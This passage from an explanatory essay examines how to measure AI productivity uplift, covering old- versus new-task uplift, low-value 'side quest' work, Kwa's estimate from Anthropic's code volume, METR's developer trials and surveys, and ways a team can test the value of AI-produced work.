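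The upper limit comes from imagining her doing the new mix of work without AI. It would take twelve hours, so before AI she could have done two thirds of it in a day. She chose four documents and four pull requests instead, so those must have been worth at least two thirds as much as the new mix. The new mix is therefore worth at most one and a half times as much as the old one, an uplift of no more than 50%.

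Statisticians face the same problem when they measure inflation. They can compare the cost of last year's purchases at last year's and this year's prices (a Laspeyres index), or do the same for this year's purchases (a Paasche index). The two give different answers because shoppers buy more of what has become relatively cheap. Under similar assumptions, the true change in the cost of living lies between them. METR credits this result to the economist Konüs, who published it in 1924.

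In the engineer's case, hours take the place of prices. Her old work takes 75% of the time it used to, and her new work takes 67% of the time it would have taken. The time needed to produce a given amount of value has fallen to 71% of what it was. Dividing one by each figure gives the three uplifts.

### Cadillac tasks

The gap between value and uplift on new tasks is widest when AI makes possible a task that nobody would have done before. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, compares this to selling a luxury Cadillac at the price of a Toyota. Someone who would otherwise have bought the Toyota is better off, but by less than the difference between the two cars' old prices, because he would never have paid that much extra for the Cadillac.

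Suppose the sales manager works 40 hours a week, and AI doesn't speed up any of her usual work. She now spends one of those hours building and checking a dashboard with AI, which would have taken her 16 hours by hand. The dashboard is worth as much to her as an hour and a half of her usual work.

Her uplift on old tasks is zero. Without AI, her new week would take 55 hours, with 39 for her usual work and 16 for the dashboard, so her uplift on new tasks is 38%. The value of her week has risen by about 1%, from 40 hours' worth of usual work to 40.5. If she had built something equally useful that would have taken 64 hours by hand, her uplift on new tasks would be 158%, but the value of her week would still have risen by about 1%.

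Cunningham and Whitfill show this with a demand curve, which plots how many dashboards she would build at each time cost. The gain in value is the area under the curve between the old cost and the new one. The uplift on new tasks counts the whole rectangle, here 15 hours saved on one dashboard. But she would have spent at most an hour and a half on the dashboard, so her actual gain is half an hour. The rectangle overstates the gain by a factor of 30, and this factor has no upper limit.

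One of them builds personal apps, and his decision to start shows roughly how much an app is worth to him. Earlier tools had already made such apps easier to build, but he didn't bother until a later model made it easier still. An app was therefore worth more to him than the effort of building it with that model, but less than the effort of building it with the earlier tools.

Cunningham describes a similar case of his own. Suppose he spends five minutes a day having ChatGPT do a literature review that would have taken him eight hours by hand. If he also spent five minutes a day on such reviews before ChatGPT, and produced far less in that time, the value of his work rises by about 5% under the standard economic model for an unchanged split of time, even though he seems to be doing 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day. The uplift on the tasks he already did is only 1%.

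The example also explains why it matters when a survey asks people how they spend their time. Cunningham calculates the gain in output if AI makes some tasks five times as fast and those tasks take up a tenth of the day. The answer depends on whether they took up a tenth before AI or do so now, and on the elasticity of substitution between them and other work:

| Elasticity of substitution | A tenth of the day before AI | A tenth of the day with AI |
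|---|---|---|
| 0 (cannot replace other work) | 8.7% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 12.0% | 26.2% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 (replaces other work easily) | 40% | 8.7% |

Cunningham guesses that AI mostly helps him with easily replaceable work, such as literature reviews and charts. When the elasticity is 2, tasks that take 10% of the day with AI took only about 2% before. Someone who asks how people spend their time now and applies the first column would estimate a gain of 40%, when the true gain is 8.7%.

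METR suspects a related error in Tamkin and McCrory's 2025 estimate that the Claude chatbot could raise productivity across the economy by about 17%. Tamkin and McCrory combined the 11% of work tasks for which people regularly used Claude, weighted by wages, with an estimated fivefold speedup on those tasks. The weights predate AI, which would normally make the estimate too low. METR thinks it is too high, because people bring Claude the jobs within each category on which it saves the most time. A translator may finish one paragraph five times as fast but speed up less on the rest of her translations.

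Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, says this example is unconvincing because chatbots can translate or write a whole document and the categories are already narrow. Timing a translator's entire workload with and without AI would show which view is right. The newsletter describes it as more plausible that Cadillac tasks help explain why people feel far more productive while national statistics show modest growth. Cunningham and Whitfill also suggest this, although they only suspect that such tasks are common.

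### When the order fails

Cunningham and Whitfill assume that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. The philosopher Toby Ord has criticised their assumptions about utility functions, the formulas used to value completed tasks. Windfall Trust reports that Cunningham and Whitfill acknowledged simplifying but replied that their main conclusion also holds under broader assumptions.

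The choice of formula matters. Suppose AI doubles the engineer's speed at every task, but the second half of her output is less useful than the first, so her day's work is worth only 41% more. Her uplift is 100% on both old and new tasks, so the value of her work has risen by less than either uplift. The reply is still right about the order if value is measured in working time, because she would have needed two days to produce the same value without AI. But a company that pays for AI with money should care about the 41% increase in value.

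Cunningham and Whitfill also prove a version of the order in hours gained instead of percentages. This version assumes that an hour of the person's other time, such as leisure, always has the same value, but not that twice the work is worth twice as much.

For side quests, it matters more that both versions assume people allocate their time well. If the sales manager builds the dashboard for fun and it is worth only 15 minutes of her usual work, the value of her week falls by 2%, but her uplift on new tasks is still 38%. The measure depends on how long the dashboard would have taken by hand, so it is the same whether building it was a good choice or a poor one.

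A choice that makes sense for one person can be bad for the team, as the analyst's ten-page report was. A team should therefore compare the value of its work with the time everyone spends on it.

METR lists further complications. People choose tasks by how much they think AI speeds up the work, and they may be wrong. They sometimes accept slow progress to learn a tool that will help them later. There is also no standard way to divide a day into tasks. These problems can even make uplift on new tasks lower than uplift on old ones. For example, an engineer who overestimates AI's help with debugging may move to debugging work on which it barely helps.

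### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

Kwa has tried to estimate the uplift in value from a count of code. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each merged on average eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa wanted to know how much faster researchers would have to work at everything to get the same benefit. His July 2026 estimate starts from a common formula for research output:

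output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

The exponent β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. He also assumes that AI does not help with thinking, writing or other work. Output then rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.83.

The same assumptions can produce all three measures. If researchers still spend half their time coding but now code eight times as fast, they could do their old work 1.78 times as fast, and their new work would take 4.5 times as long without AI. Kwa's 2.83 lies between these two figures and is much lower than the eightfold rise in code.

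The estimate also measures what researchers can do, not the company's overall progress, which depends on computing power too. Under one formula that Kwa cites, a 2.83-fold gain for researchers would speed up overall progress only 1.77-fold. That is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that AI had fallen well short of doubling the overall pace.

Kwa also divides code into low-stakes code, which AI speeds up greatly, and high-stakes code, which it speeds up much less. Depending on how much of the coding was low-stakes before AI, this reduces the estimate to between 2.33 and 2.66. He then considers three reasons why even that might be too high.

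One is verbosity. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers wrote code both with and without AI, and their code was about 1.83 times as long when they could use AI (the plausible range is 1.22 to 2.57). If the same ratio holds at Anthropic, eight times as much code is equivalent to about 4.4 times as much after adjusting for length, and the uplift falls to between 1.84 and 2.08.

Kwa doubts that verbosity explains much more than that. At the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code, the amount of code per person was 2.5 times its old level. It rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times that level in the next two quarters. Newer models do not seem much wordier, so most of the later growth should be real. He admits that code could become more bloated if researchers no longer have time to read it.

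Another possible reason is barely useful code, like the visualiser and web interface that Kwa's colleagues built. Suppose half of Anthropic's new code were worth a tenth as much as ordinary code. The eightfold rise would then be equivalent to a 4.4-fold rise in ordinary code, and the simple formula would give 2.1 instead of 2.83. But the formula already assumes that each extra batch of code adds less value than the one before. Kwa therefore argues for a further discount only if people produce more of this code than the model predicts, for instance because they allocate their time badly.

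They may do so because coding with AI is fun. Kwa doesn't put a number on this, but we can use his model to estimate the effect. If researchers would do best to spend half of their time coding but enjoy it so much that they spend 70%, they have 40% less time for everything else. With eight times as much code and 0.6 times as much other work, output rises by a factor of √(8 × 0.6), or about 2.19.

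If we assume that these researchers were allocating their time well, the extra coding suggests that code can easily replace other work, and Kwa's model gives an uplift of 2.86. We can't tell from records of code and working hours whether that assumption is right. Kwa expects poor allocation to matter more as AI improves, whereas verbosity probably adds a fairly constant factor.

Kwa concludes that the uplift from coding agents at Anthropic is probably above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. Nate Rush thinks a twofold uplift is plausible but that Kwa relies too much on a single measure. Rush says that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold. The simple formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6. Rush also worries more than Kwa about who counts as a contributor,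 since Anthropic includes anyone who has written code in the past twelve months.

Rush's discounts are guesses too, but Kwa's own figure for verbosity alone lowers the estimate to about 2. Any substantial amount of barely useful code would lower it further, unless AI also helps with other work. If AI made that other work 1.3 times as fast, the original 2.83 would become 3.22. Anthropic could narrow the range by randomly sampling merged code and checking how much of it anyone still uses.

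### Why GitHub seems to give a different answer

Kwa also concludes that code and other research work are not strong complements, meaning that researchers do not need them in nearly fixed proportions. If they did, even instant coding would only free the half of the day that coding used to take. Researchers could then do twice as much of everything, so code could at most double. It rose eightfold. For other elasticities, Kwa calculates what would have had to happen:

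| Elasticity of substitution | Speed of coding compared with before AI | Share of time spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 1.5 | 5.7 times | 70% | 2.86 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

Kwa puts the elasticity at 0.5 or more because he thinks it implausible that coding has become more than 23 times as fast, or that contributors spend less than 17% of their time on it. Demirer and colleagues' calibration gave 0.25, which seems to contradict him. In Kwa's model, that value would mean that coding had become about 270 times as fast and took up 1.5% of researchers' time.

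Kwa's elasticity is between a researcher's code and all her other work, and she can move time from one to the other. The GitHub elasticity is between the output of one stage of software production and the human effort at the next, which is held fixed. Demirer and colleagues call their calibration only suggestive. A researcher can also learn something from running a script once, without anyone reviewing or releasing it, whereas a public project has to go through every stage to reach its users. Code could therefore strongly complement review on GitHub without strongly complementing thinking at Anthropic.

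The disagreement also affects Kwa's estimate less than it seems to, because an elasticity of 0.25 would still give an uplift of about 2.5. It matters more that he infers the value of code from people's decision to write it. Demirer and colleagues observed what happened to the code afterwards. Interactive agents raised lines of code on GitHub to 8.4 times their old level, almost the same increase as at Anthropic, but releases rose by only 20%. Kwa's simple formula would give an uplift of 2.9 for that increase in lines.

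Releases are also an imperfect measure of value, since one release can contain far more improvements than another. But the comparison shows how much an estimate based on lines of code can differ from a count taken closer to the user. Anthropic also reports that human review has become a bottleneck and that its staff now come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue, which offers some support for complementarity.

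### What a team can measure instead

A team can avoid much of this guesswork by recording what its work changed. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Nobody would have spent four years on those fixes, so the estimate measures uplift on work that would not otherwise have been done. The drop in errors is a much better measure of the fixes' value, although even a thousandfold drop is worth little if the errors rarely affected anyone.

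Most teams can keep similar records of their analyses, features and research results:

| Measure | How to record it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed | The reader notes the planned decision before opening an analysis, and the actual one afterwards | Analyses that rightly confirm a risky plan |
| Features used | Count the people, other than the author, who still use a feature after three months | Tools that people rarely need but need badly, such as one for restoring lost data |
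| Results reused | Count the later projects that rely on a result, query or piece of code | One-off answers that settle a question for good |

People should note their planned decision before they see a chart, because they can easily convince themselves afterwards that it influenced them. If the sales manager writes "keep the northern discount" and then cuts it after seeing the chart, she has reasonable evidence that the chart changed her decision. An experiment that leads a team to drop a bad project also adds value, though it results in no new code. The person who used the work should keep the record, since the work's author has an interest in a good result.

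The strongest test of a feature is to switch it off for a week, if that is safe, and see whether anyone asks for it back. Page views are less reliable because they can include people who opened a dashboard by accident and automated programs that load it every night. Reuse needs a similar check, because an agent may copy an old query into ten new analyses without anyone deciding it was useful.

These measures can become targets too. An analyst whose bonus depends on how many decisions their analyses change will look for trivial decisions to change. The team can reduce the temptation by leaving the figures out of individual appraisals and asking what each change was worth in money or working time.

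Cunningham suggests testing the value of tasks by requiring a little tedious work first, such as one or five minutes of form-filling, and seeing which tasks people drop. A team could try this for a week by asking for a short written reason before an agent starts work. If people withdraw half of their requests, they probably didn't expect much from those. The remaining requests may still not be worthwhile, because the people making them may have overlooked the time their colleagues will spend on them.

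A manager can estimate the value added by following up a random sample of the work. Suppose the sales team builds 60 read-once dashboards in a quarter at $155 each, for a total of $9,300. Each took half an hour to produce instead of 16 hours, so the team could claim to have saved 930 hours, worth $93,000. The manager picks 20 at random and finds that three changed a decision, with a total benefit of $2,700. That suggests a benefit of $8,100 for all 60, and a loss of $1,200. The estimate is rough, since anywhere from three to about 20 of the 60 could have changed a decision, but even 20 equally useful dashboards would have brought in $18,000, far less than the $93,000 claimed.

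The sample may also help her decide what to stop. Suppose eight of the 20 dashboards, including all three useful ones, began with a stated decision. Those eight cost $1,240 and returned $2,700, while the other twelve cost $1,860 and returned nothing. With so few dashboards, that could be luck, so she should check whether the pattern holds in the next quarter's sample before she rules out dashboards that don't begin with a stated decision.

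## Testing people's own reports of their gains

Asking people how much AI has helped them is much quicker than following up a sample of dashboards, which takes months. To answer, they have to guess how long a job would have taken without AI and compare that with the time it took. In 2025, METR ran an experiment that compared such guesses with measured times.

### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) followed 16 developers through 246 real tasks on large open-source projects between February and June 2025. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers had contributed to them for five years on average. Each developer listed tasks that needed doing, such as bug fixes, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided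 whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI. Before starting, they had expected it to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Outside experts' predictions were even further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

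The developers were fairly good at judging time in general. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with how long each task took (1 is a perfect match), and the measured times were themselves hours that the developers reported. But they could not say how long a task done with AI would have taken without it, or the reverse.

In the podcast episode *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*, Becker told McKenzie that he would call such reports unreliable, but not necessarily too optimistic, because the experiment was small. McKenzie suggested that programmers lose track of time when absorbed in a problem. That can't be the whole explanation, because these developers had recorded their hours for each task.

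People can also underestimate how much AI helps them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot in which developers wrote a small, self-contained program. Those with AI finished 56% faster but estimated their gain at about 35%. The paper attributes the difference between the two trials to task complexity, which is plausible, though the participants and tools also differed.

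*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of studies of coding assistants, finds that perceived effects are more often positive than objective or statistically tested ones. *Vibe Coding* (2026), another review, reports a gap of about 70 percentage points between the highest claims, which come from companies and users, and the lowest independent measurements. It argues that Anthropic's staff survey and METR's trial differ "by measurement method alone", since both used models of similar age. But Anthropic's staff were also doing different work from METR's participants, and they were free to add tasks that suited AI.

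Computer logs don't establish whether the reported gains are real either. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82.3% of surveyed developers said AI tools had made them more productive, and logs showed that the number of characters typed per month grew much faster among AI users than among others. But developers who spent their time on side quests would produce the same pattern.

### Where the time went

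Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings by hand, noting about every ten seconds what the developer was doing. They dropped recordings with technical faults, rule-breaking or times that didn't match the developer's own report, which left 84 hours. When AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share prompting, waiting for output, reviewing it and doing nothing visible on the screen. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9% of their time and waiting took 4%.

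The researchers also examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown. They found evidence for five:

- The developers expected too much of AI.
- They already knew their projects very well, so they had less need of help.
- The projects were large and complex, and developers said AI did worse in them.
- The AI was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.
- It lacked knowledge about the projects that nobody had written down.

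The evidence on nine other causes was mixed or missing, and two of those bear on side quests. With AI, developers wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take. (Kwa's figure, from ten of these developers, is 83%.) Some of the extra code may be work they added because it had become easy. But developers who said their tasks had grown saw less of a slowdown than the rest, so the added work may not explain the slowdown. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort. A person might sensibly accept slower work if it is easier, and easier work may also feel quicker, though the trial didn't test that.

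Becker and colleagues found evidence against the remaining six possible causes, including an unfamiliar editor, cheating and the use of outdated models. They warn that 246 tasks are too few to test each cause separately.

### Why the slowdown is out of date

The 2025 slowdown was measured with models from before agents could work alone for hours, so it does not describe current tools. Becker and colleagues said at the time that better models might speed up the same developers on the same projects.

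METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported the results that February:

| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
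| Returning developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, so these figures alone don't prove that AI saved time. METR thinks they probably understate the time saved, because many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Some declined to take part. Among those who took part, 30–50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

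Suppose a developer has ten jobs that each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to two hours each and makes no difference to the others, so her total falls from 100 hours to 60. If she keeps those five out of the trial, its results will show no time saved.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others ran agents in the background while they worked on something else, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

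METR concludes from its conversations with participants that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data very weak evidence of how much. This conclusion relies on the developers' own impressions, which the first trial had shown to be unreliable. Turning down paid work is stronger evidence than a survey answer, but people may also refuse because they enjoy using AI, as one developer reported.

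A blogger's reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), gives some idea of the size of the bias. It found a 6% time saving across all the tasks METR published, and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour. TFD then assumed that half of the relevant work was missing and that AI helped more with the missing half, which raised the estimate to about 20%. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favour a large effect, and the data can't show how much time AI would have saved on tasks that developers never submitted.

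METR has since tried a design that nobody has a reason to refuse, because everyone gets AI. In the pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned one of two models and had eight hours to make a program for training a language model run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. The study compares two models on one task, so it doesn't show how much time either saves compared with working by hand.

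Evidence also comes from inside Anthropic, where a METR team spent 11 weeks examining performance data and staff surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The team tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

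None of this newer work repeats the comparison between people's believed and measured gains. Workers may have become better at judging AI's effect, or the effect may have grown to match what they already believed.

### Asking 349 technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers. They included 129 academics or PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders or managers. METR asked about the value of their work as well as their speed, and defined value as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable".

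Three questions concerned value. In the first, people estimated how many months they would have needed without AI "to deliver equally valuable work" to last month's. In the second, they imagined that their team was replacing them with people who had the same skills and knowledge but no AI, and answered "how many copies of you would it need to hire?" The third was about a fraction of the value, and METR intended its answers to be roughly the inverse of those to the first, so somebody who would have needed two months should answer one half. For the speed question, people estimated how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI.

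The median answers to the value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, and the median answer on speed was 3 times. METR had expected the speed figure to be higher than the value figures, but was surprised that the gap was not larger. It was also surprised that answers to the first and third value questions didn't match, which suggests that the wording alone can change the result.

Respondents also estimated in retrospect what their gain had been in March 2025, and the median was 1.3 times. Developers in METR's trial believed they had a similar gain in the same months, when they were in fact slower. The survey covered different people and different work, so the 1.3 could be right for its respondents, but the trial gives reason to doubt self-reports like this.

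METR found its participants through GitHub, academic directories, the social network X and its staff's contacts. About 2% of the people it emailed replied, though the rate was much higher among its staff and their networks. People with strong views about AI may have been more willing to finish a long questionnaire. METR paid about 70% of participants an average of $200, which may have drawn some who were less interested in the subject.

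METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They knew about the earlier trial, and METR weakly favors the view that this made their answers more accurate. But they may have overcorrected, or their work may leave less room for AI to add value.

METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. Two had public work that METR could check, and it concluded that both had overstated their gains. Two more described agents doing things that METR doubted agents could do. One seemed to have agents producing an impressive amount of useful work, though METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity more than in value. The other two had given too little information to judge. Because METR checked only the most extreme answers, this doesn't show whether someone who claimed a twofold gain was exaggerating.

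Survey respondents also said what they would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29% of that month's salary. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because the question was hypothetical and partly because employers, not employees, receive most of the value of the work.

### What a trial and a survey each leave out

Suppose an analyst's planned work for the week takes 40 hours by hand and 30 with AI. She spends the ten saved hours on dashboards that would have taken 90 hours by hand but are worth only four hours of her usual work.

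| Method | What it finds |
|---|---|
| Trial on her planned tasks | 25% less time, or 1.33 times the speed |
| Survey question about speed | 3.25 times (130 hours of work in 40) |
| Survey question about value, if she judges well | 1.1 times |
| Survey question about value, if she thinks the dashboards are worth 20 hours | 1.5 times |

The trial measures her planned work correctly but leaves out the dashboards, because she fixed the list of tasks before the coin flip. Fixing the list keeps people from inflating the result with extra output, but it also means the trial doesn't measure what they do with the time they save. In this example she wastes most of that time, so the trial overstates AI's benefit. It would have understated the benefit if the dashboards had been worth 30 hours.

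If a survey includes the dashboards, the respondent's answer depends on how much she thinks they are worth. Asking about speed avoids that judgement, but it counts all 90 hours as if somebody had needed the work.

METR (2026) tried a third method, using 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful work by hand. Dividing this by the time the staff had spent gave savings of 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person. METR treats these figures as a loose upper limit on the real gain, since the model's estimates were usually longer than people's. Over a few days, several staff also estimated how much faster Claude Code had made them, and every estimate was lower than the figure from their transcripts.

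Transcripts record side quests that a trial would miss, but don't mark them as side quests, so METR could identify some only by asking staff. One staff member reviewed eight pull requests and judged that three and a half were work they wouldn't have done without AI. Those made up about 47% of the estimated hours that all eight would have taken by hand.

### A test for one team

A team can combine these methods to study its own side quests. Before starting a task, the analyst writes down what it is, whether she would do it without AI, and how long she expects it to take, including checking. She also estimates its value as the number of hours of her usual work she would give up to have the result. This takes a minute or two, and she has to do it first because seeing the result may change how she remembers her expectations.

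Next, the team can randomise AI use on whichever tasks people will accept. Most people won't do half of their work without AI, but they may let a coin flip decide whether they use it on jobs that would take less than an hour. The result will then be rough and apply only to short jobs. If the team's tasks vary as much as those in METR's first trial, the average difference could be zero in a trial of 40 tasks even if AI was cutting the time by a third or increasing it by nearly half.

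For side quests, it makes more sense to randomise whether the work starts, which lets everyone keep using AI. Suppose staff propose 20 extra dashboards and scripts in a month. The manager sets aside anything urgent and flips a coin for each remaining idea, so that about half go ahead and the rest wait a month. She then asks whether people still want the ones that waited. If they have lost interest in eight out of ten, nobody would probably have missed much of what went ahead either. With only ten ideas, the true share could be anywhere from under half to nearly all, so she should repeat the exercise before making a rule of it. The test also fails if people quietly have an agent build the delayed ideas anyway.

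METR advises companies to ask managers or productivity researchers about the value of their colleagues' work because it expects them to give more grounded answers, though it hasn't tested this. A manager sees the results but not the hours that went into them, and one who argued for buying the AI tools has a reason to rate their value generously. The team can therefore ask the person who did the work how long it took, and ask that person and the manager separately how valuable it was.

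People reporting their gains need to understand the question in the same way. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* recommends that outsiders run surveys of AI uplift, and treats answers as most reliable when respondents know exactly what each kind of uplift means. In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. A small team can't do much about its sample size, but it can ask for a number of hours instead of offering broad bands.

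After a month, the people who were meant to use the work estimate its value again, without looking at the first figure. The analyst's record might then look like this:

| Task | Expected value | Time spent by everyone | Value after a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund report (planned) | 6 hours | 4 hours | 6 hours |
| Script that checks prices (extra) | 3 hours | 2 hours | 8 hours |
| Dashboard of sales by region (extra) | 5 hours | 5.5 hours | 0 hours |
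| Tool that summarises meetings (extra) | 4 hours | 3 hours | 1 hour |

She expected the three extra tasks to be worth 12 hours, and they took 10.5. A month later they had turned out to be worth nine, a net loss of 1.5 hours, even though the script was worth four times the hours it took. A month is too short to judge some work, such as a tool for the annual accounts, so she can mark those tasks to review later.

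She can also use the record to correct her next forecasts. Overall, she expected a third more from the extra tasks than they returned. If that continues for a few months, she can take a quarter off each new estimate before deciding whether to start. With that correction, she would have valued the regional dashboard at less than four hours, and she might have noticed that building and checking it would take longer.
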